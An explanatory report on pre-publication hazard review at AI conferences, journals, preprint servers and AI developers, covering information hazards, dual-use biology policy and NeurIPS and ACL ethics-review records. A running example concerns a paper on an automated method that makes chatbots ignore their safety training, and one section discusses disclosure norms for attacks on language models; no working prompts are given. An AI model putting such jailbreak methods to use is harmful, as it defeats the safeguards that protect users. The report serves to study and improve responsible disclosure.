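# Pre-publication hazard review at AI conferences, preprint servers, journals and AI developers

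## What does hazard review look for, and when does it happen?

Hazard review checks, before research comes out, whether publishing it could help someone do harm. AI conferences, preprint servers (websites that post papers before peer review), journals and AI developers each do some version of it. Biologists have done it for longer. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) recounts how the anthrax letters of 2001 drew attention to published work that an attacker might use, and how the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005 to advise on such cases. Imperiale and Casadevall both sat on the board for nine years. Much of the vocabulary of hazard review comes from that period.

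### The basic terms

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A paper with false results can also do plenty of damage, but finding errors is the job of ordinary peer review.

One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar who knows when the household will be back. A family might tape a note to its front door asking the courier to leave parcels next door until Sunday. The note is accurate and the courier needs it, but a burglar could also use it to infer when the family will be back.

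Bostrom distinguishes several forms of risk, three of which come up constantly in hazard review. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises even without such detail, when a capable reader learns that something is possible, or roughly how to do it, and can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to potent information that was already public. Cutting the sequence or code from a paper therefore removes the data hazard but can leave the idea hazard in the paper's abstract.

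Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Physicists had used "dual use" to mean civilian and military, and a 2004 US National Research Council report gave it this broader sense. Taken literally, the term covers nearly everything, so the NSABB defined a smaller class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious and broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) lists materials, methods and published information among the possible sources of danger. A review of papers deals mainly with the information a reader can learn from them.

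The word "directly" is important in that definition. The principles of the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) refer to results that could do harm with only minor modification or none. Imperiale and Casadevall found the definition useful for excluding whole fields, such as cancer research, but hard to apply to the remaining papers, because "reasonably anticipate" requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make.

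In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC rules. It focuses on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Its definition of serious societal consequences includes information hazards. The literature still mostly uses the term DURC.

Marginal hazard is the harm that publication adds to what is already possible with public information. A note on the door saying a family is away tells a burglar little if a week's post is already piled on the doorstep. Researchers whose work raises concern can often argue similarly that their method is a small step from published work, so holding it back would achieve nothing. Sometimes they are right. But Bostrom points out that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and a paper that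 singles out a good one shortens the search even if all the information in it was already public. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because trying to hide an idea signals that it is valuable. A reviewer therefore has to compare what would happen with and without the paper. The fact that the information is already public settles that comparison only if the people who would misuse it would have found it anyway.

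### What else ethics review covers

AI conferences review hazards as part of ethics review, which covers much more. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors about misuse, but also about pay for crowdworkers, consent, privacy, copyright, discrimination and environmental damage. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, likewise lists safety and security alongside copyright and the treatment of data annotators.

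A rough way to tell these concerns apart is to ask whether the harm would still occur if nobody read the paper. A misuse hazard depends on a reader who learns something from the publication and acts on it. Underpaying crowdworkers, taking people's data without consent and ignoring a copyright holder's licence all do harm whether or not the paper appears. Bias does harm when somebody deploys a system, often with good intentions. Plagiarism wrongs the original author, and NeurIPS handles it under separate rules with separate penalties.

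Privacy violations can involve both harm done during the research and harm caused by publication. In its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for computational linguistics conferences, gives the example of authors who used a falsified account to get into a website, scraped private posts and released them with the usernames attached. Rejecting the paper cannot undo the deception, but it can still keep usernames that a stalker might use out of circulation.

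The number of ethics flags at a conference is a poor measure of how many dangerous papers it received, because the review categories don't separate misuse from other concerns. An earlier NeurIPS list gave ethics reviewers eight areas to assess, including "safety and security". That heading is broader than misuse, since NeurIPS's current notion of safety also includes side effects. Deception and surveillance, which can involve misuse, are listed elsewhere. Venues also differ in what they send to ethics review. Under the ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a lapse in copyright, consent or transparency does not by itself justify a full ethics review, and reviewers can simply ask the authors to fix it.

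### The four steps

Every check, wherever it takes place, has a trigger, an assessment, a remedy and a decision.

A person's concern or a rule can trigger a hazard review. At a conference, the trigger is usually an ethics flag, a mark by which a reviewer or chair sends a paper to ethics review. An impact statement, in which authors describe the good and bad consequences their work might have, can prompt a flag. The US policy of 2012 instead used a list, covering any project that combined one of 15 pathogens and toxins with one of seven worrying effects (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Lists are quick to apply and leave little to argue about, but Imperiale and Casadevall compare them to searching under a lamppost, because most microbes that could cause trouble are not on them. Judgement can catch hazards that are not listed, but the outcome depends heavily on who reads the paper.

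Next, someone assesses the flagged work. At a conference, this is an ethics reviewer, a volunteer who studies flagged papers and advises the programme committee. Judging the threat takes different expertise from judging the science. Holtcamp describes a paper on a mousepox strain that killed normally resistant mice. The technique might have worked on smallpox, but neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information about smallpox proliferation that would have helped them judge the danger. NSABB members held security clearances for this reason.

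The remedies run from light to heavy:

- **Added discussion:** the authors describe the risk and their precautions.
- **Redaction:** the authors or editors remove specified content and publish the rest.
- **Restricted access:** only approved people, or people who accept certain conditions, get the code, model or data.
- **Delay:** publication waits, for example until the owner of a vulnerable system has repaired it.
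- **Refusal:** the venue does not publish.

A venue can also accept a paper conditionally, publishing it only if the authors make specified changes. Those changes have to be workable as well as sensible. The NSABB first recommended redacting two papers on H5N1 influenza, then reversed itself, partly because no agency would take responsibility for giving the redacted details to scientists who needed them.

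The last step is deciding what to do, and the person who made the assessment rarely makes that decision. NeurIPS ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The NSABB could only advise journals. Under the new US policy, an independent body makes recommendations on risky projects and the funding agency decides. Records of what assessors advised therefore do not show what happened to the papers.

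### One paper, from company to journal

Suppose a team at an AI company finds an automated way to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The draft paper describes the method, lists prompts that work, links to the code and compares several defences.

At the company's internal review, managers can still drop the paper, cut the prompts, keep the code private or delay the whole release for three months. They can also warn the other companies whose chatbots are vulnerable, which is most useful before anything is public. NeurIPS asks authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Suppose the company cuts the prompts, withholds the code for now and approves the rest.

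The team then sends the paper to a preprint server. The server's staff can decline it or hold it for a closer look, but by then the paper is finished, and the team can post it elsewhere. Once the paper is posted, people download it, and they keep their copies even if the team later replaces the file. Imperiale and Casadevall worried that preprints in biology could let work appear even if journals declined it.

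NeurIPS does not reject a paper because a preprint exists, and it tells reviewers not to look for preprints, to protect the authors' anonymity. This is sensible for fairness, but it means a reviewer trying to estimate marginal hazard may not know that the method has been online for weeks. If a reviewer objects, the authors can answer in writing but cannot submit a revised paper during the response period. They make changes after acceptance, in the final or "camera-ready" version, where they get an extra page and NeurIPS expects them to take account of the reviewers' comments. They can add a discussion of misuse or put conditions on the code, which is still private. NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short time after the conference. It can also investigate later and revoke the paper's publication status, but this does not affect the preprint.

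Authors may also submit a longer version to a journal. This step comes last because NeurIPS forbids them to submit the same work to another archival venue while it is under review. The journal's editor can consult a security expert and require cuts, but effectively only to the new material.

Hazard review can happen before or after a paper becomes public. If the team had waited for the conference's decision before posting a preprint, reviewers would have had far more to decide. US biosecurity policy has moved the check earlier, to the research proposal, because, as Holtcamp explains, a manuscript's spread is almost impossible to control once it has been written. Experiments can still produce surprises that an early check misses, so the 2026 policy also requires scientists to keep re-evaluating their work as it goes on.

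### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a hazardous paper that gets through. A false alarm is a harmless one that reviewers flag or hold back.

Hazard review sometimes raises false alarms. Holtcamp reports a study in which Megan Morgan and colleagues screened 734 research registrations at the US National Institutes of Health, flagged 1.6 per cent (about 12) as possible DURC, and cleared all of them on closer reading. Those false alarms took up some reading time, but others do more harm. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin without its sequence, because existing antisera seemed not to work against it. Later research showed that available sera did neutralise it. Imperiale and Casadevall still think that withholding the sequence was responsible given what the editors knew, but it kept other laboratories from checking the claim and discovering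 sooner that the alarm was false. A broad rule can hinder research in the same way across a whole field. The microbiologists' society ASM, in a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objected that the 2026 policy's wide categories could stop research that the country needs against outbreaks.

Misses are much harder to see. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that hasten flowering, and military researchers later drew on it to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Holtcamp doubts that anyone would have flagged it. The thesis is a miss in hindsight, but it may not be one if reviewers are judged by what they could reasonably have anticipated. The link between the harm and a particular paper is also unusually clear in this case. Most people who misuse research do not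 cite their sources, the harm may come decades later, and a paper can be hazardous even if no one ever uses it.

If hazardous papers are rare, even fairly good reviewers will also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, 10 of them hazardous, and its reviewers catch 8 of the 10 but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless papers. They will raise about 208 flags, of which about 200 are false alarms. The two hazardous papers they missed will be among roughly 9,800 unflagged ones. If the chairs recheck 300 of those at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is about 6 per cent. If they recheck a quarter, the chance is about 44 per cent. Finding a missed paper in either case also depends on the second reader recognising the hazard.

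The US policy of 2026 provides for something similar. Its independent review body may audit up to 25 per cent of "negative attestations" each year. These are scientists' written statements that their proposals fall outside the policy. The attestations concern funding proposals rather than papers, but a venue can likewise estimate how many hazardous papers it misses only by reading a sample of those nobody flagged.

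### Kappa and alpha

Nobody has a list of the truly hazardous papers, so researchers often measure whether reviewers agree with each other instead. Simple percentages are misleading because most papers get no flag, so reviewers would agree on most papers by chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each flag 10, but only 4 papers get a flag from both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, which is 88 per cent of the papers. If each had flagged 10 papers at random, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent on average.

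Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the reviewers agree less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two reviewers, missing ratings and graded scores such as "low, medium, high". For these 100 papers it is about 0.34. Neither number measures accuracy, since two reviewers who both overlook the same dangerous paper count as agreeing.

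## What happens to a paper flagged at an AI conference?

A flagged paper's authors usually get advice on how to reduce the risk, or at least discuss it, and the conference then accepts or rejects the paper on its technical merits. Sometimes the conference attaches conditions to acceptance, and very occasionally it rejects a paper on ethical grounds. The fullest records come from NeurIPS and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Both have published more about how many papers reviewers flagged than about what happened to those papers.

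### The NeurIPS process

NeurIPS reviewers answer an ethics question on their review form. They can tick "no or very minor" concerns, a clear major concern, or one or more specific areas, such as safety and security, in which they want an expert's opinion. NeurIPS asks reviewers to seek an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if true, and not to lower the paper's score while they wait for that review.

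A reviewer who is sure about a concern does not need an ethics review and can simply describe the problem in the ordinary review and alert the area chair, who runs the discussion of the paper. NeurIPS gives two examples of clear cases, both involving misuse. One is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which breaks the conference's code of ethics outright. The other is a paper that ignores the dual-use implications of its method. The committee can ask for changes to such a paper, or reject it and suggest another conference. Counts of ethics reviews therefore leave out some of the clearest misuse cases.

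In the earlier example of a paper on making chatbots ignore their safety training, a reviewer can simply object if the authors admit they never warned the affected companies. If the authors did warn them but plan to release code that still works on older chatbots, the reviewer may not know whether that is acceptable, and can tick "safety and security" to get an ethics reviewer's opinion.

NeurIPS (2026) similarly tells reviewers in the evaluations and datasets track to flag a paper only if it seems to raise an ethical issue and they don't feel able to judge how serious it is or suggest a fix. One of its examples is a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that lacks proper access controls, when the reviewer doesn't know the best practice in that field.

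In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to read up to five papers each. Most worked from 6 to 20 July, after the technical reviews were in. An ethics reviewer confirms or refutes the flagged concern. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) also ask reviewers to raise any concerns that nobody flagged and to judge whether the authors have done enough to address the risk, though they don't have to eliminate it. The ethics reviewer can suggest further precautions or conclude that there was never a problem.

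Authors saw their reviews, including any ethics reviews, on 22 July. They had until 27 July to write a first response and until 3 August to discuss the paper with reviewers and the area chair. Some ethics reviews could arrive later, because emergency volunteers were on call until 13 August. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to answer late reviews too.

The advice then goes to the programme committee, which alone decides. NeurIPS describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When the committee has rejected papers for gross violations of the code of ethics, authors have received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The programme chairs, who run the whole review, now make this decision, but NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reserved it for area chairs.

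A paper can also fail on ethical grounds without anyone recording an ethical rejection. The scoring scale lists unaddressed ethical considerations as one possible reason for the lowest score, so a technical reviewer can give a paper that score for ethical reasons without involving an ethics reviewer.

NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but it does not label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. This privacy protects authors from the embarrassment of a mistaken flag. It also avoids giving readers a list of papers that might be dangerous, which would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. However, outsiders cannot check how well ethics reviewers do their job, and have to rely on whatever totals the organisers release.

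### Triage by ethics chairs

ACL Rolling Review reviews papers, and authors can then "commit" a reviewed paper to a particular conference, which makes the final decision. A reviewer or an action editor (Rolling Review's counterpart to an area chair) can flag a paper, but must give a reason. As an extra step before the ethics review, ethics chairs decide which flagged papers need a full one.

The chairs and reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review defines as an increased risk of harm beyond the current norms of the field. This is a rather odd standard for misuse hazards, because it measures a paper's added risk against what researchers in the field normally do instead of what a malicious reader could already find. A typical paper therefore passes even if its whole line of research is risky, though ACL Rolling Review does note that norms evolve.

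The schedule for ethics review is tight. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for the 2025 conference, sets a target of 48 hours for sorting flagged papers. It calls for two ethics reviewers per paper where possible and recommends a pool of at least 150. The ethics chairs should send their recommendations to the programme chairs at least 48 hours before authors hear the result. That gives the programme chairs enough time to read a recommendation, but probably not to negotiate changes to a difficult paper with its authors.

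Triage greatly reduces the number of papers that need a full ethics review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers and editors flagged 391 papers in the rounds that fed the 2024 ACL conference, and the ethics chairs sent 75 of them for full review. The chairs commented directly on about 10 more that had minor problems. About 20 others dropped out because the authors withdrew them or the organisers rejected them without review. At least one ethics chair looked at each remaining paper before setting it aside. A single chair could therefore dismiss a paper after a quick reading, and the report describes no second check on those decisions.

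FAccT has a similar arrangement, except that the programme chairs examine flagged papers themselves and can then bring in extra reviewers with the right expertise. Two other large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, also have ethics rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* covers how authors and reviewers should behave during review, and leaves the ethics of the research itself to a separate policy. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), written by the organisers of that review, names ICLR among the conferences that had taken steps to set ethical expectations by 2021.

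### The NeurIPS record

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics review | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | not published | not published |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | not published | not published |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | not published | not published |
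| 2025, main track | 21,575 | not published | not published | not published |

In 2020, the pilot year, NeurIPS sent a paper to ethics advisers only if a reviewer had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). Thirteen papers met both criteria. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven conditionally. According to the programme chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), some authors had to rewrite their impact statements to discuss risks and precautions more clearly, and others had to remove problematic datasets. The area chair checked the camera-ready version before the acceptance became final.

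NeurIPS rejected four of 13 flagged papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one of 265 in 2021, but it had changed which papers it sent to ethics review. In 2021 it sent every flagged paper, however poor the technical reviews, and most would have been rejected anyway, so an ethical objection could not change their result. Bengio and colleagues report that 16 per cent of the flagged papers, or about 42, were eventually accepted. Eight papers were accepted on ethical conditions, which they all met. If all eight were among the 42, roughly one in five of the flagged papers that got in had to meet such conditions first.

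The single main-track rejection in 2021 happened partly because the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the camera-ready deadline. The separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late that year. Reviewers flagged 10 of its papers, and the track rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

Two reports give different counts of the papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) lists 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, a total of 500. The conference's report on its 2023 process (NeurIPS, 2023) gives the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, a total of 474. Neither report explains the difference.

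The discrepancy affects one of the organisers' conclusions. The 2023 ethics chairs were pleased that reviewers had flagged 107 datasets papers, down from 112 the year before, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the 2022 chairs had counted 81, which would make 107 an increase. Submissions to that track more than doubled, so the share of papers flagged fell to 11 per cent on either count, from 25 per cent if 112 were flagged in 2022 or 18 per cent if 81 were. The lower share is weak evidence that the papers had improved, since reviewers may have flagged less readily.

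For 2022, only the datasets track has published anything about how serious the ethical issues were. Of its 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs judged the issues minor in two of these papers and serious in 25, and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the remaining four. The track chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues do not report.

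In the most recent count, NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers, nearly double the number for 2023 and 5.48 per cent of submissions. To review each flagged paper twice, the 377 ethics reviewers would have had to average slightly more than five papers each, and NeurIPS asked no one to take more than five.

NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers in its 2025 fact sheet but does not give the number of papers flagged. Two retrospectives by the NeurIPS chairs, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), cover acceptance rates, score calibration and negligent reviewers, but not ethics review. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September and does not appear to have published a count of flagged papers for that year either.

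### The ACL record

The ACL's ethics committee keeps a table of past ethics reviews, *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, so that new ethics chairs can estimate their workload. The table includes reviews from ACL itself, its North American and European counterparts (NAACL and EACL), and EMNLP, which covers empirical methods. These are the usable rows.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
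|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 (but see below) |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | see below | 4 recommended |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | blank |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

EMNLP 2021 is missing here because its row lists 145 conditional acceptances from only 76 reviewed papers. Several conferences left their rows empty.

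The last two columns are less exact than they look. For ACL 2024, the original table lists 51 papers under "conditional accept", but the chairs' report shows that 51 is the number of papers with minor or major issues. After full review, one paper had no issues, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues, and the committee recommended rejecting four. These 56 papers are fewer than the 75 originally chosen for review, perhaps because of the papers that dropped out.

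The next step for a flagged paper depended on whether its authors committed it to ACL. The chairs followed up on 24 papers with minor issues and 26 with major ones (27 elsewhere in their report).

| Ethics committee's verdict | Followed up | Committed to ACL | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Major issues | 26 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended rejection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

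Three of the four papers that the committee wanted to reject were never committed to ACL. Papers with major issues were also committed much less often than papers with minor ones. Their authors may have been revising them or may have chosen another conference, or the papers may also have had poor technical reviews. ACL does not say how many of the rejections were for ethical reasons. The three papers with major issues that ACL accepted got in because of author responses and senior area chairs' recommendations, despite the committee's concerns.

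A count of zero rejections can also be misleading. At ACL-IJCNLP 2021, the ethics chairs recommended rejecting two papers, but both were rejected on technical grounds first. An area chair at the same conference rejected another paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review. The programme chairs asked the ethics chairs to weigh in, and they let the decision stand because they didn't want to establish that only ethics review could lead to such a rejection. The conference's official count is still zero. For EMNLP 2023, the table lists two rejections, but the chairs remark beside them that no paper ended up rejected for ethical reasons. The ten rejections at ACL 2025 could also be recommendations, and the outcomes listed for that conference cover only 138 of its 154 reviewed papers.

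The EACL 2026 ethics chair was unsure what had happened to the flagged papers. She first met the programme chairs after the acceptance notices had gone out, and they told her that there had been no conditional acceptances. She thought some area chairs might still have used the ethics reviews in their decisions. The ACL 2024 chairs had already asked future organisers to tell ethics chairs which papers were accepted. Without that information, ethics chairs cannot tell which of their recommendations were followed.

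Checks on compliance also vary. NeurIPS had area chairs inspect the final version of conditionally accepted papers in 2020, and ACL's programme chairs checked accepted papers in 2024 to see whether the authors had taken account of the ethics review. EMNLP 2022 accepted 29 papers with specific ethical comments but did not check whether the authors acted on them.

### What ethics reviewers catch

Most flags concern data, privacy, bias or research practice. The 2023 NeurIPS report breaks down the main-track flags by area, but its percentages are wrong because the chairs divided the 2023 counts by 362 (their main-track total for 2022) instead of 395. The corrected shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because reviewers could name several areas.

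| Area flagged, NeurIPS 2023 main track | Papers | Share of 395 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 122 | 30.9% |
| Privacy and security | 91 | 23.0% |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 83 | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 76 | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 63 | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 61 | 15.4% |
| Failure to comply with the code of ethics | 53 | 13.4% |
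| Legal compliance | 39 | 9.9% |

"Inappropriate potential applications and impact" is the category closest to misuse. It accounts for about 19 per cent of the flagged papers, or roughly six in every thousand submissions. This is only a rough guide to misuse hazards, because the category also covers human rights concerns that don't depend on a malicious reader, and some papers on security flaws were probably flagged under "privacy and security" instead.

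The share of misuse-type concerns seems to have been fairly stable. In 2021 it was 52 of 265 papers, or just under 20 per cent. The 2023 report shows only 13 per cent for 2022, but that year reviewers didn't have to name an area. They left it blank for 80 papers and answered "I don't know" for 38. If those two groups don't overlap with each other or with the rest, 244 papers had a named area, and 19 per cent of those raised misuse-type concerns.

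The 2021 organisers gave examples of the misuse hazards they saw. Some papers described, with little consideration of the possibility of misuse, text, image or voice generators that could produce convincing fake content for misinformation campaigns. Others dealt with facial or voice recognition for surveillance. A few problems were closer to a classic information hazard, such as attacks on publicly deployed systems whose operators had not been adequately warned before publication.

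Ethics reviewers mostly recommended a fuller discussion of the problem. In more serious cases they asked for extra experiments, a different dataset, better documentation, or limits on who could get the data or code. Only the limits on access do much to hinder a reader who wants to misuse the work, and Bengio and colleagues do not report how often reviewers recommended them.

Attacks on large language models were one of three prominent themes at ACL 2024, along with building text collections and using language models in sensitive fields such as health and law. The ethics chairs advised researchers to follow computer security norms. Researchers should disclose the intent of their work, get legal advice before starting, protect any data they handle, and notify the company whose product is vulnerable before publishing, so that it has a chance to fix the problem. ACL says researchers can still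 publish if the company has fixed the flaw, but does not say how long they should wait for a company that does nothing.

This advice is more useful for hazard review than a request for more discussion, because it can reduce the harm without removing anything from the paper. But it works best for flaws in a product that one company controls and can update. Many attacks on language models also work on copies that people have already downloaded, which the company cannot repair.

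### What keyword searches found later

Technical reviewers miss papers too. In 2021, late in the review process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and found papers using them that nobody had flagged. They also searched for papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found some that reviewers had overlooked. The 2022 organisers ran similar searches for terms such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "biometric data generation", and found more.

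None of the organisers published how many papers these searches found, so the size of the problem is unknown. A search also finds only what the organisers know to look for. It works well for withdrawn datasets, because an author who uses one normally has to name it. But it could miss a paper with a new way to break into a system, which might use no suspicious words, and flag hundreds of harmless security papers that use many.

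Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically and early, so that ethics review would not depend entirely on reviewers' flags. Relying on flags alone is risky because another set of reviewers would often have flagged different papers. A few searches at the start of the review take little effort and leave time to consult the authors. The searches in 2021 and 2022 were mainly for withdrawn datasets and biometric technology, so organisers who cared most about misuse would need a different list.

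### Why so many flags are false alarms

Reviewers didn't name an area of concern for 115 of the 419 main-track papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2022. The organisers had to read all 115 to work out what the concern was, and they found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. In the datasets track, reviewers named an area for all 81 flagged papers, but 50 of those also had no apparent issue.

The 2021 results were similar. In about 35 per cent of the flagged papers read by two ethics reviewers, neither saw an ethical issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented. Others had flagged plagiarism, which belonged to a different procedure, because the organisers had mistakenly listed it on the form as an example of an ethical issue.

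The 2022 form gave technical reviewers no space to explain why they had flagged a paper, so an ethics reviewer might receive one marked "privacy and security" with no further detail. In 2023, NeurIPS made reviewers name at least one area. ACL Rolling Review requires a written justification, but it complained in 2024 that for a "huge majority" of flagged papers, reviewers left the field blank or wrote "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". At least some of these flags must have been mistakes, since a reviewer with no ethical concerns has no reason to flag a paper.

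Many other false flags came from reviewers who thought that an ethical considerations section was compulsory. ACL Rolling Review also lists several types of paper that people wrongly assume always need an ethics review:

- papers that use or describe data
- studies that employ human annotators
- datasets on sensitive topics, such as misinformation
- work in high-stakes fields such as medicine, education or law
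- papers about the ethics of language technology

Reviewers should flag a paper only for a specific problem with what the researchers did or with how people might use the work. A dataset for detecting misinformation might also help someone write misinformation that escapes detection, but this possibility does not automatically justify a full review. The guidance is sensible given the workload, but it could let some hazards through, because a reviewer who senses a problem they can't explain may now stay silent.

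ACL's advice not to flag papers by topic is compatible with the NeurIPS searches, which picked papers by topic. An organiser who searches for a topic is only choosing papers for a second look, and can discard most of them quickly. A flag that goes straight to two ethics reviewers takes much more work. The NeurIPS organisers found in 2021 that ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper to tell whether it had dealt with a problem, and had little time to do it.

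Triage mostly moves false alarms to an earlier stage. At ACL 2024, only one of the 56 papers that went through full review had no issue, but the ethics chairs had already sorted through 391 flags. ACL-IJCNLP 2021 saved time by preparing standard text for common problems, which more than half of its reviewed papers (110 of 195) had. Misuse hazards are less likely to fit a template, but handling routine cases quickly could leave ethics reviewers more time for them.

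### Review as education

The organisers do not regard the small number of rejections as a failure. Bengio and colleagues described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and said they aimed to prompt reflection. They sent even hopeless papers to ethics reviewers so that every author would get feedback to use in later work. Luccioni and colleagues likewise preferred setting norms to imposing penalties. They pointed out that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, and that many researchers have no access to an institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects.

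Some evidence suggests that authors learn from the process. All eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 were revised as required, and some authors told the organisers that the feedback had helped them. But authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31 per cent), though some who did not reply may have withdrawn their papers or made changes anyway. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and cited NeurIPS as an impetus. If so, the conference may have had more influence on research never submitted to it than on the papers it reviewed.

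A case from computer networking supports the emphasis on norms. In 2015, the programme committee of the SIGCOMM conference received a paper by researchers who had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to study internet censorship. After a long debate, the committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that oversight by a research community can suffer when its members haven't yet agreed on the relevant norms.

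The educational approach works less well for misuse hazards, though. Authors who forgot to discuss bias can learn to discuss it in their next paper. If a paper contains a working method for doing serious harm, its authors may learn just as much from the ethics review, but anyone who reads the paper can still use the method. Undisclosed vulnerabilities are a partial exception, because authors who have not yet posted a preprint can still warn the affected company before the paper appears.

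## Do impact statements and checklists bring hazards to light?

Impact statements and checklists get most authors to write something about the consequences of their work, but there is little evidence that they reveal misuse hazards a reviewer would otherwise have missed. It makes sense to ask authors, because they know their method better than any reviewer does and have had months to think about what someone could do with it, but they also have the most to lose from answering frankly.

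### From statement to checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, good and bad. The organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses" in this section. It did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

NeurIPS promised in its FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that this invited confusion. An author could reasonably have concluded that a bland statement was safe and that a frank one might lead to an ethics review. About 9 per cent of submissions had no impact statement, though every accepted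 paper needed one in its final version.

NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs had surveyed authors, who wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. That discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it, but authors could use the page for something else.

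By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, reproduce in full. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a justification. Most of the questions concern reproducibility and good scientific practice, but three are relevant to misuse:

- Does the research conform to the NeurIPS code of ethics?
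- Does the paper discuss both positive and negative societal impacts?
- Does it describe safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse?

The first two questions still appear in NeurIPS checklists attached to 2026 papers. Under the guidance, authors should consider harms from technology that works as intended, technology that gives wrong results, and misuse. Suggested precautions include restricting access to a model and publishing defences along with attacks.

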